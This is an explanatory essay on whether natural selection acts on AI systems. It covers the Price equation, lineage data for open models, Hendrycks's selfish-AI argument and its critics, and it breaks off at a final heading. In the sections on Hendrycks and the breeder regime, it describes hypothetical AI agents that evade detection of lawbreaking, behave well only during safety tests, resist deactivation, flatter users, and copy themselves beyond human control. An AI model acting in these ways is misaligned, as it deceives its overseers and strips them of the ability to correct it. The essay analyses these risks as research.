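# Evolutionary pressures on AI systems and whether competition can be steered toward human values

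## How selection can act on AI systems

In natural selection, a trait becomes more common because its carriers leave more descendants than others do. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it requires neither genes nor life, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems vary, and people copy some into millions of products, build new systems out of them, and drop others within months. A trait that leads people to copy a system will tend to spread, even if no one intends it to.

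Such traits may or may not be good for people. A firm may adopt an assistant because it gives sound advice, or because users find it hard to stop using it. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish systems. Others think that people can steer the process, much as breeders do with dogs and wheat. Human values here are what people care about, both on reflection and in the moment, which can differ from what they click on or buy. Both sides rely on the same small body of evolutionary theory, mainly three conditions and one equation.

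### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection: members of a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. He did not specify how traits are inherited, so they can pass through culture as well as DNA. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Similarly, an AI market in which every product gains users can still shift towards one kind of product.

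For natural selection to change a population, the trait must be heritable, but fitness need not be. Godfrey-Smith (2007) made this point in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, correcting Lewontin's third condition, which required fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. The resemblance can be loose, since offspring need only be more like their parents than like a random member of the parents' generation.

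The best evidence on whether AI systems meet these conditions comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers usually start from published weights, which they train further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress to run on cheaper hardware (quantisation), extend with a small trainable module (an adapter), or combine with the weights of other models (merging). Uploaders often name the parent model, which makes it possible to draw family trees.

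Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees in a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and holds 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, only two of which have children of their own. To test for family resemblance, the researchers turned each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other labels) into a list of weighted terms and measured how far the lists overlapped. Relatives were much more alike than random pairs, as Godfrey-Smith's version requires. Across 320,065 recorded parent–child links, the child kept the parent's licence about 85% of the time.

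Licence labels don't describe behaviour, though, so a tree of licences cannot show whether honesty is inherited. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) came somewhat closer by tracking the ability to handle images along with text. This study also used labels, but they stand for something a model can or cannot do. It found strong inheritance for this one trait. Of 1,526 recorded fine-tunes of models with the ability, 65.9% kept it, while only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunes of text-only models (0.218%) gained it.

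In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2.56 million Hugging Face models up to February 2026 and linked about 685,000 of them into a network of parents and children. Most models have few or no offspring, and a small minority account for a disproportionate share. Selection on a trait requires that the trait be associated with having more offspring, but early release or a famous name could also produce this uneven distribution. The network shows that some models have far more offspring than others, but does not establish which of their traits, if any, contributed.

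The conditions for selection are easiest to show for open models, because their parentage is public. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with some independence, usually consists of a model plus instructions, tools and stored memory, and any of these can vary. A developer who builds the next agent by customising the last one passes on its traits, and Hendrycks adds that agents can imitate each other. Training recipes (the data, code and reward rules that produce a model) differ between laboratories, and laboratories copy recipes that work. Firms differ in how they test, price and release their products. They keep their routines from year to year and copy rivals who do well. Hendrycks's example is the companies that pushed addictive short clips on their users after TikTok had succeeded with them. Researchers have already applied the formal theory to organisations.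 For example, *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* treats online communities as the units that vary and spread. The conditions plausibly hold for agents, recipes and firms too, but the evidence is examples like these rather than records of descent.

### Individuals, generations and fitness

What counts as an individual depends on the question. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) has the tidiest definition for models. The root of a tree is a pretrained model that was not fine-tuned from another, and every other model has exactly one parent, the model whose weights its training started from. Merged models don't fit this definition because they have several parents, but they made up only about 2% of the network that Wei and colleagues built. A million running copies of one model are best treated as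 one abundant type, because they share weights and therefore most of their traits.

Researchers disagree about what a model must inherit to count as a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted a model as derived only if it took over another model's weights; sharing an architecture or code was not enough. Hendrycks counts reused architectures, datasets and training environments as inheritance even when the new model is trained from scratch. The wider definition is better for questions about behaviour, because a laboratory that borrows a rival's method of rewarding its models may reproduce the rival's problems without using any of its weights. A lineage is therefore a set of AI systems that inherit weights, training recipe or policy (the rule by which a system picks its actions) from one another. The drawback of the wider definition is that there is rarely a public record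 of what a recipe was derived from.

Selection can favor a type that reproduces faster, even if it leaves no more offspring per parent. Most textbook statements of natural selection assume that all parents reproduce at once and are then replaced by their offspring, which is true of annual plants and many insects but not of most organisms. Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample in which two types of organism reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of about 1.41 (the square root of two) a day, so A takes over. In the same way, a model family with a new version every month could overtake a better-liked one with a new version every year.

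*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines fitness as a lineage's relative growth over a fixed interval of time, which is its share of the population at the end divided by its share at the start. For AI, fitness is how much people copy, deploy or build on a system or its design during that interval, compared with its rivals.

Different measures of a model's success can disagree badly. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, the French developer Mistral's models were the basis for 57% of new derivative models in December 2023, but its downloads never rose to match. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had few derivatives for its size, but two of its models handled up to 75.6% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the survey's June 2025 figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. A trait that makes a model pleasant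 to use may do nothing to make it worth building on.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to write any change in a population's average trait as the sum of two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the value of a trait and $\bar{z}$ its average, $w$ is fitness relative to the population's average, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait's value between a parent and its descendants. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when those with more of the trait spread faster. The other part is the transmission term, the average change from parent to descendant, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, describes this term as covering every evolutionary process other than selection.

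The average among descendants is $\mathrm{E}[w(z + \Delta z)]$. Subtracting the parents' average, $\mathrm{E}[z]$, gives the change in the average, $\mathrm{E}[wz] - \mathrm{E}[z] + \mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]$. Since $w$ averages to one, the first two terms equal the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

An invented example shows how the two terms work. Of 100 AI assistants, 40 flatter their users and 60 are candid. Each flatterer leaves an average of 1.2 copies in the next generation, and each candid assistant leaves 1.0. After one generation there are 48 flatterers and 60 candid assistants, so the flattering share has risen from 40% to 44.4%, even though nobody made any assistant more flattering. If developers then retrained some of the 48 to be candid before the next count, that share would fall.

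| Flatterers retrained | Flattering | Candid | Selection term | Transmission term | New flattering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 | +4.4 points | 0 | 44.4% |
| 10% | 43.2 | 64.8 | +4.4 points | −4.4 points | 40.0% |
| 25% | 36 | 72 | +4.4 points | −11.1 points | 33.3% |

The selection term is the same in every row because retraining doesn't change how popular flattery is. Retraining counteracts the effect of that popularity, and at 10% the two cancel. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, treats this balance as the core of many problems in biology, including how harmful mutations persist. If mutation produces a disadvantaged type at rate $\mu$ and selection acts against it with strength $s$, the type settles at a frequency of $\mu/s$. In the example, candour is the disadvantaged type. It spreads one-sixth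 more slowly than flattery ($s = 1/6$) and retraining supplies it at a rate of one-tenth ($\mu = 1/10$), so $\mu/s = 0.6$ and 60% of assistants are candid.

People can act on transmission, by changing what the next version is like, or on selection, by changing what spreads. If an app store ranked flatterers lower, so that they spread at 0.9 instead of 1.2, their share would drop to 37.5% in one generation without any retraining. The lower ranking would keep working as long as it stayed in force, whereas retraining would have to continue for as long as flattery helped systems spread. If developers retrained a quarter of the flatterers once and then stopped, the share would fall to 33.3%, climb back to 37.5% a generation later, and then reach 41.9%, above where it began.

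The Price equation holds for any numbers because it follows from definitions, and critics have compared it to a footballer saying the plan is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a newcomer to football does need to know this. A more practical problem is that the equation doesn't establish causes. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that treating its two terms as separate causes requires substantive assumptions about what causes what. If the flattering assistants were also cheaper, and buyers cared only about price, the selection term would still be +4.4 points, but a campaign to put users off flattery would have no effect.

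When the trait in question is fitness itself, the special case is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves a version of it: if descendants are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, so it can never fall.

### Selection, training, design and survival

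The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry distinguishes a wide and a narrow sense of "natural selection". The wide sense covers Darwin's whole cycle of variation, inheritance and reproduction, while the narrow sense covers only one contributor to change. From here on, "selection" is used in the narrow sense, meaning the first term of the equation, to separate it from several other processes that also change AI systems and that people often confuse with it.

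Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in whichever direction reduces its errors. There is one model before each step and one after, so no variant multiplies at another's expense. Gardner defines selection as the part of change that comes from variants becoming more or less common, and calls the rest transmission. By this definition, gradient descent is transmission. If the training signal rewards flattery, gradient descent can make a model flattering without any competition. Selection occurs when, for example, a developer trains twenty versions and keeps the best two.

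Even then, whether a process is called selection depends on the unit being studied. Frank shows that selection among the members of a group appears as a change in transmission when the group is the unit. For example, a laboratory that discards eighteen of its twenty candidate models is selecting among models, but in an account of competition between laboratories, the same act is part of how one laboratory's products change over time.

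Selection can act even on things that people design deliberately. Godfrey-Smith holds that variation need not be random and that a breeder's choices count as selection just as a drought does, but he adds that selection may explain less when the variation is already directed. That caveat matters for AI because, as Harris argues, the redesign of AI systems has a direction and can change almost everything in one step, whereas DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. The family trees of models on Hugging Face also show directed change. If changes were random, a model would on average resemble its parent more than its siblings. Laufer and colleagues found instead that siblings resemble each other more, so developers who adapt the same model tend to change it in the same ways. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, languages drift towards English alone, and documentation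 shrinks by about half from parent to child.

The three researchers attribute these drifts to environmental pressures, such as a market for English-language products, and they may be right. In the Price equation, however, a drift along parent–child links counts as transmission, because it reflects what developers change when they make a new model. Counting mutations does not show whether permissively licensed models then go on to have more descendants. The best-documented evolutionary trends among AI models are therefore not yet evidence of selection in the narrow sense.

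A population can change through differences in survival alone. If nobody reproduces and disease kills more of one type than of another, the mix changes, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to call this culling only a fragment of natural selection. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of differential persistence to describe systems such as microbial communities and tumours, which can last and keep their structure without clear reproduction or lines of descent at the level of the whole community or tumour. An old model that a bank keeps running for a decade because a replacement would be expensive has persisted in this sense, but later models won't inherit its traits unless someone copies it, builds on it or imitates it.

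How strongly selection acts relative to these other changes depends partly on timing. Frank argues that the more rounds of change a lineage undergoes between rounds of selection, the more transmission dominates. A commercial model may go through thousands of training steps and several revisions before any customer uses it. This gives its developers a great deal of influence over its traits, but they may use it to revise the model to match whatever is selling, in which case the market's preferences enter through the transmission term.

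### Early versions of the idea

The idea that machines could evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a new line of descent and supposed that they "will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people to exist. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin returned to the idea in a 1991 essay on artificial life. According to Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), they described its early forms as needing humans to reproduce and evolve, expected that these could give way to autonomous systems that modify themselves, and urged people to start shaping the process early.

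## The argument that competition favours selfish AI systems

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people. Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, asks what happens once that need ends. His paper opens with two invented stories. In the optimistic one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it at a price that discourages others from building their own. Its researchers are trustworthy and well-meaning, so nearly every advanced AI system has the character they intended.

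He considers this highly improbable. In his other story, many firms adapt many agents to their own purposes. People check the agents' work at first, but checking costs money, so they stop after months without errors. They then hand over vaguer tasks, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business. Agents that deceive well or are hard to switch off become common, and eventually AI systems design their own successors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument with a similar story, in which people end up without the skills to run society themselves.

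The argument behind the darker story has five premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition will weaken people's attempts to choose safer agents.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. So the most influential agents will tend to be selfish.

"Selfish" here means tending to increase one's own propagation at others' expense, whatever the intention. Examples in nature include a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest and a lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him sooner. Hendrycks also applies the word to an AI system that takes over someone's job and to one that pleads with its users not to turn it off.

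This definition is so wide that the industrial loom would count as selfish towards hand weavers. Yet Hendrycks then makes the much stronger claim that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to this step in *The Selfish Machine?*. Even a docile farm animal carries genes that are "selfish" in the sense that they are good at getting copied, but that doesn't make the animal aggressive or domineering. Hendrycks's own example of a worker bee is similar. A bee that dies stinging an intruder is an altruist as an individual, even though its death benefits the genes it shares with its relatives.

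### The agent that avoids getting caught

In Hendrycks's main example, one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law. A less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk it only where the profit exceeds the fine. The evasive agent has all the strict one's options and some illegal ones, so it should earn at least as much and sometimes more. If firms copy whichever agent earns more, the evasive one will spread, even if it rarely breaks the law. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares the evasive agent to a business that steals trade secrets or deceives regulators when the rewards are high and detection is difficult.

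How far selection favours the evasive agent depends partly on how well people enforce the law. Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal shortcut is worth $10,000 and the fine is $100,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is $5,000, so the evasive agent takes the shortcut and gains $5,000 on average over its rival. At 10%, the expected fine equals the value of the shortcut and the advantage disappears. At 20%, the expected fine is $20,000, so the evasive agent declines the shortcut and behaves the same as its rival.

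The example also leaves out how others respond to an agent's character. Customers may pay more for an agent that reliably obeys the law. A firm whose agent is willing to deceive regulators has to worry that the agent will deceive the firm too. An agent that misjudges its chances of getting caught could also do worse than one that never tries to cheat.

### Whether the conditions for selection hold

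Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect many different agents. Armies, retailers and private users want different things, several agents can work in parallel, and a varied group often judges more accurately than a single expert. He adds that a varied population of AI systems will be more resilient and so spread more. This last reason is weak, because a benefit to the whole population gives no single developer a reason to supply variety, and Hendrycks himself warns elsewhere that evolution does not work for the good of the species. Customers' differing needs are still enough reason to expect many different agents. But thousands of products may run on a few underlying models and differ little in the traits that matter, such as honesty, which would leave selection little to act on.

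The family trees of open models already suggest that later systems will resemble earlier ones. Boudry and Friederich accept this but think the resulting natural selection is weak. Developers borrow from rivals and sometimes redesign a system wholesale, so lineages become less distinct, and the success of any one has less influence on which traits survive. But borrowing doesn't protect people from harmful traits, because a developer that copies a rival's method of keeping users hooked exposes its own users to the same behaviour.

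Some AI agents will spread more than others, and it matters which traits make the difference. Hendrycks suggests accuracy and efficiency, but also appearing useful, resisting deactivation and seeking power. The case is strongest for appearing useful, because people who rate an AI system's answers can only reward what they believe is right, so they will sometimes reward the system for agreeing with their mistakes.

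*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) starts from the same pressure but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI systems chosen for their usefulness are likely to become submissive and sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) rather than selfish, with the danger that they will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs. The disagreement is partly about what "selfish" means, because a system that gains users by flattering them in ways that harm them is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, however submissive it seems. The substantive disagreement is about whether selection also favours domination.

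To argue that competition favours selfish AI systems, Hendrycks relies mostly on deactivation. People will more readily switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that runs much of a company. This explains why some systems last, but a system can last without leaving descendants. Buyers who foresee the problem may also avoid products they could never get rid of.

### Whether people can still choose safer systems

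Hendrycks argues that people have little real control over which AI systems get copied, because they choose under competitive pressure. His evidence is mostly historical. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to see commercialisation as necessary. He sees a similar trend in the technology. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later neural networks are more capable, but even their makers don't fully understand them. These cases show developers giving up things they valued in order to compete, but not that the systems themselves became more selfish.

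Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine* that other competitive industries have become safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights, so an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, which Boudry attributes largely to public fear of radiation.

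Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example, but credits regulation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years under a federal regulator that must approve new aircraft. Both explanations are plausible, and both depend on people noticing plane crashes, so aviation is a good precedent for harms that buyers or regulators can see. It is a poor precedent for harms that users enjoy, because someone whose assistant flatters them into a bad decision may never realise it, and may recommend the assistant to friends.

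Hendrycks's best reason for doubting that humans can correct selfish AI systems is that harmful tendencies can stay hidden. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he explains that people with such tendencies hold back when they expect punishment, and pass the tendencies on to their children. Volkswagen's cars had software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Similarly, if developers discard every AI system that fails a safety test, the remaining systems will include some that are safe and some that behave well only during tests, even if none intends to deceive anyone. Inspecting a system's internals instead of its behaviour avoids this problem, although he expects selection to favour systems that evade such inspections too.

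### Kin selection

The claim that selection favours selfishness has well-known exceptions. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises someone else's. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and worker ants raise the queen's young without having any of their own. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed when a gene for such behaviour can spread:

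$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the cost to the altruist, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is how closely the two are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an act leaves the altruist with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Helping a full sibling satisfies the rule, because $rb$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 1, but helping a cousin does not, because $rb$ is only 0.375.

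Relatedness matters because relatives tend to carry the same altruistic gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* entry illustrates this with a game. When two altruists meet, each gains 11 units of fitness, and when two selfish individuals meet, each gains 5. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gains 20 and the altruist gains nothing. If individuals pair up at random, the selfish type always does better. If they meet only their own type, altruists do better, gaining 11 each against 5. In a population with equal numbers of each, altruists do better when more than about 77% of partners are of the same type. Altruism can evolve when its benefits go mostly to other altruists, whether or not they are relatives.

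Copies of one AI model share all their inherited traits, so a model that helped its own copies could spread even if the benefit barely exceeded the cost. Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will favour one another over people, who are more closely related to cows than to AI. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion about people. They do not carry an AI system's inherited dispositions, so kin selection gives no reason to expect the system to help them.

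Kin selection doesn't unite all AI systems against people either. Hamilton's rule depends on whether the recipient is more likely than average to carry the altruistic trait, not on overall similarity. Humans, for example, share most of their genes but don't treat every stranger as a sibling. One company's model would therefore have a kin-selected reason to help its own copies, but generally none to help a rival company's model.

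### Reciprocity

Individuals who help each other in turn need not be related, or even belong to the same species. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites from the mouths of much larger fish. If a predator attacks, the large fish sometimes waits for the cleaner to leave its mouth before fleeing. The biologist Robert Trivers explained this as direct reciprocity. The large fish will want cleaning again, so the cleaner's survival is worth some risk. In simple models, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation if the chance of meeting again exceeds $c/b$, the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. With a cost of one and a benefit of three, that chance must be above one in three.

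In indirect reciprocity, helping earns an individual a reputation that leads third parties, rather than the recipient, to return the help. For cooperation to evolve this way, the chance that others know an individual's reputation must exceed $c/b$.

Hendrycks grants that reciprocity may work while AI systems are about as capable as people. Once they are far more capable, he argues, people will have little to offer them, much as ravens have little to offer people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that involving people in decisions would only slow AI systems down. This is a good objection to direct reciprocity if people lose everything an AI system could use, but a gap in ability alone is not enough. A cleaner fish is far weaker than the fish it cleans, yet it does a job that the other fish cannot do for itself. People own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide what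 to deploy, so they have a great deal to offer even to much cleverer systems. Hendrycks's objection therefore depends on a forecast that people will give these things up, which is more about economics and politics than about evolution.

The objection is weaker against indirect reciprocity, because the person who receives help does not have to give anything back. AI systems might treat even powerless people well if other people or AI systems refused to deal with systems that did not. But those people and AI systems would have to care about the treatment of humans in particular, and the theory does not guarantee that they would.

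Dispositions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Humans sometimes protect animals that will never repay them, and some campaign against factory farming. An AI system that became helpful while people still decided what happened to it might remain helpful afterwards. Hendrycks would reply that systems which use resources on unrewarded kindness lose to systems that don't. That is true if competition is fierce enough, but a dominant system with resources to spare could show some kindness without losing its position.

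An AI system can help people without being altruistic in the biologist's sense. An assistant that gains users by giving good advice has sacrificed nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, behaviour that benefits both sides evolves much more easily than altruism, needs no special mechanism, and works between species. As long as people's choices determine which systems spread, selection can favour helping people. Hendrycks's case is much stronger for a future in which human approval no longer affects which systems get copied. He and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* both present that future as the end of a gradual process.

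### Group selection and moral reasoning

Altruism may also spread because groups with more altruists outcompete other groups, as Darwin suggested of human tribes whose members sacrificed themselves for one another. But selfish members benefit from others' help without helping in return, so they increase within each group even as their groups lose to more altruistic ones. In one simple model, groups split when they grow too large, and each split eliminates another group. Altruism then spreads if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds $1 + n/m$, where $n$ is the maximum size of a group and $m$ is the number of groups. If groups have up to ten members, the benefit must exceed 1.1 times the cost when there are 100 groups, and three times the cost when there are five.

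Hendrycks thinks groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that include people, unless the people added something of value. He also notes that competition between groups encourages kindness within them and hostility between them, as among chimpanzees, and he is right that this offers outsiders little protection. But the groups now competing are mostly firms and states, which contain people as well as AI systems. A firm whose AI agents cheat its staff should do worse than one whose agents don't. The same pressure could also favour agents that serve their firm loyally but harm the public.

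Moral reasoning might make AI systems kinder without any such competition. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people have gradually extended moral concern far beyond family and tribe, and a more intelligent AI system might extend it further. Hendrycks replies that relying on this requires believing that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people if AI systems apply them, and that AI systems will act on them. A utilitarian AI system, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might replace people with machines that produce more pleasure from the same energy. A Kantian one, bound never to use people merely as means, might refuse to kill or lie to them but take no interest in their welfare.

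These are good reasons not to depend on moral progress, though they don't show that AI systems will lack morals. Selection could also undo such progress. Kindness that a system acquires by reflection enters the Price equation through the transmission term, but it will become rarer again if kind systems spread more slowly than the rest.

### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument reaches extreme conclusions without a formal model, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how thoroughly a researcher should validate a model before announcing such a figure. He also complained about the anecdotes. One is about a dog in Paris that learned to push children into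 the Seine because people rewarded it for rescuing them. Another, which Cowen thinks is probably false, is about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty.

He wanted a model to include two things. The first is that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He observed that few people want ruthless employees or research assistants, so it is unclear how much ruthlessness they would want in their agents. The answer might differ between a trading program and a tutor.

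Cowen also drew on the economics of hiring. An employer who cannot watch a worker's effort can tie pay to results. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can let the worker bear all the gains and losses, and the outcome can be as good as if the employer had watched. A worker who dislikes risk needs steadier pay, which weakens the incentive, so the worker will shirk somewhat. Cowen expected AI systems to do a fair amount of work even then. If they did none, people would stop investing in them, and selection would favour more diligent ones.

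Both suggestions would improve the argument, but neither guarantees a more optimistic conclusion. An AI system can also please people by flattering them. A contract works only if the AI system values the payment people can offer and people can measure the results they care about. The agent that avoids getting caught exploits this need for measurement, because its employer can measure profits and fines but cannot see undetected crimes. Researchers, including Lo and Zhao, have since built formal models in which alignment can persist under some conditions even though it slows an AI system's reproduction.

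### How strong the pressure would have to be

In lecture slides on the paper, Hendrycks describes the risk as "a question of degree" because, he argues, AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection and only its intensity is uncertain. But the direction of selection is also uncertain. The conditions ensure that some traits will spread at the expense of others, and the traits that spread could be honesty and good service.

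Suppose the direction is bad, as with the flattering assistants described earlier. The outcome then depends on the same balance between selection and retraining. If the selfish type has an advantage $s$ and people convert a fraction $k$ of its descendants in each generation, its share settles at

$$\frac{(1+s)(1-k)-1}{s}$$

or at zero if that number is negative.

| Share corrected each generation | Selfish type spreads 20% faster | Selfish type spreads 40% faster |
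|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 93% |
| 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | 0% | 30% |

With the same 20% advantage, selfish systems could end up as 88% of the population or disappear from it, depending on how much people correct them. Hendrycks argues that competition will push $s$ up and $k$ down, but he estimates neither. Concealment makes the outcomes worse than those in the table. If people corrected 20% of the flatterers they could detect, a variant that escaped detection would keep its full advantage and eventually take over.

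Correction would also fail if AI systems began to copy themselves without anyone's approval, because even a small advantage would then be enough for selfish systems to spread. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". They object to Hendrycks's argument mainly because people currently breed AI systems for traits they want, but they agree that superintelligent systems competing in the wild could pose a grave danger.

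## Who decides which AI systems are copied: breeding and open ecosystems

Whether AI systems go feral depends on who controls their copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two possibilities in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. In the breeder regime, people decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria, as when a company tests several versions of a model and releases the best one. In the ecosystem regime, AI systems spread by their own success in an open environment, and nobody decides which ones multiply, as when a program copies itself from computer to computer on its own.

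The three researchers fear the ecosystem regime because parasites have evolved in simulations of it. In Tierra, a virtual world that Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes as a digital soup, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one sets a goal for their evolution. Some became parasites, short programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably produces cheating and deception, even in very simple systems.

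They therefore expect evolvable AI to become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects despite having no intelligence. Tierra's programs never left the computers that hosted them, though, so they are evidence about what the ecosystem regime would produce, not about how likely AI systems are to enter it.

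### A new major transition

In 1995, Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes a major transition as one in which entities that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole, after which only the whole can reproduce independently. The complex cells of plants and animals probably arose this way, from a bacterium and a host cell that had each lived alone. *The evolution of AI* (2026), on Open Forum, counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

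Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could come next, as a "Life 2.0", because evolution would act on new kinds of unit in a new medium. Evolution could also be much faster. An animal's offspring do not inherit what it learned, but an AI system can pass on everything it has learned and redesign its successors without waiting for lucky mutations.

Szathmáry warned in his institute's announcement that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would not be a major transition under the strict definition, because people would not become parts of a larger reproducing whole. But the original list of transitions was looser than that definition, and critics complained that it lacked theoretical unity, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). Self-copying AI systems that took over people's computers and electricity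 would be just as dangerous whether or not this counted as a major transition.

### Dogs and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich's more reassuring view relies on a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can still differ greatly in how well natural selection explains them. Godfrey-Smith places populations in a multidimensional "Darwinian space", with paradigm cases at one end and marginal cases at the other.

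Natural selection works best when offspring closely resemble their parents but occasionally differ. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply without changing. Selection also works better when a small change in a trait makes only a small difference to fitness, so that a population can improve step by step, and when success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. AI models do poorly on some of these conditions. A computer can copy a model's weights perfectly, so new variants have to come from somewhere else, usually from developers, who may change a great deal at once.

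Boudry and Friederich think it matters more whether selection is blind or directed by someone with foresight. Aircraft designs evolved partly by trial and error, but engineers also understood aerodynamics and could predict which changes would help. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is similar, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

Their main analogy is the dog. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People bred many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and when a dog attacked humans, they often killed it or kept it from breeding. Dog breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness.

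Domesticated animals need not be safe, since some breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them too. Their argument shows that selection can produce docile AI systems when the people in charge want docility and can recognise it.

Harmful behaviour is easier to recognise in dogs than in AI systems, because a bite leaves a visible mark. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". He also described unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best with no plan to change the breed. The market for AI assistants resembles unconscious selection more than deliberate breeding. Millions of users keep whichever assistant they prefer, and their choices can make the next generation more flattering without any of them deciding that it should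 be.

Müller and colleagues object to the analogy for a different reason. They argue that breeders changed traits such as the colour of an animal's fur or the taste of its milk, which had no effect on who was in control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which has allowed people to control other animals. They overlook the many dogs that people bred to be controllable, but nobody has ever bred an animal cleverer than its breeder. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that runs a company's computers needs to plan and get around obstacles, and both abilities would also help it evade control. Boudry is right that the ability to escape doesn't create a wish to, but it does make any mistake about what a system will do more serious.

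### When competition makes the choice

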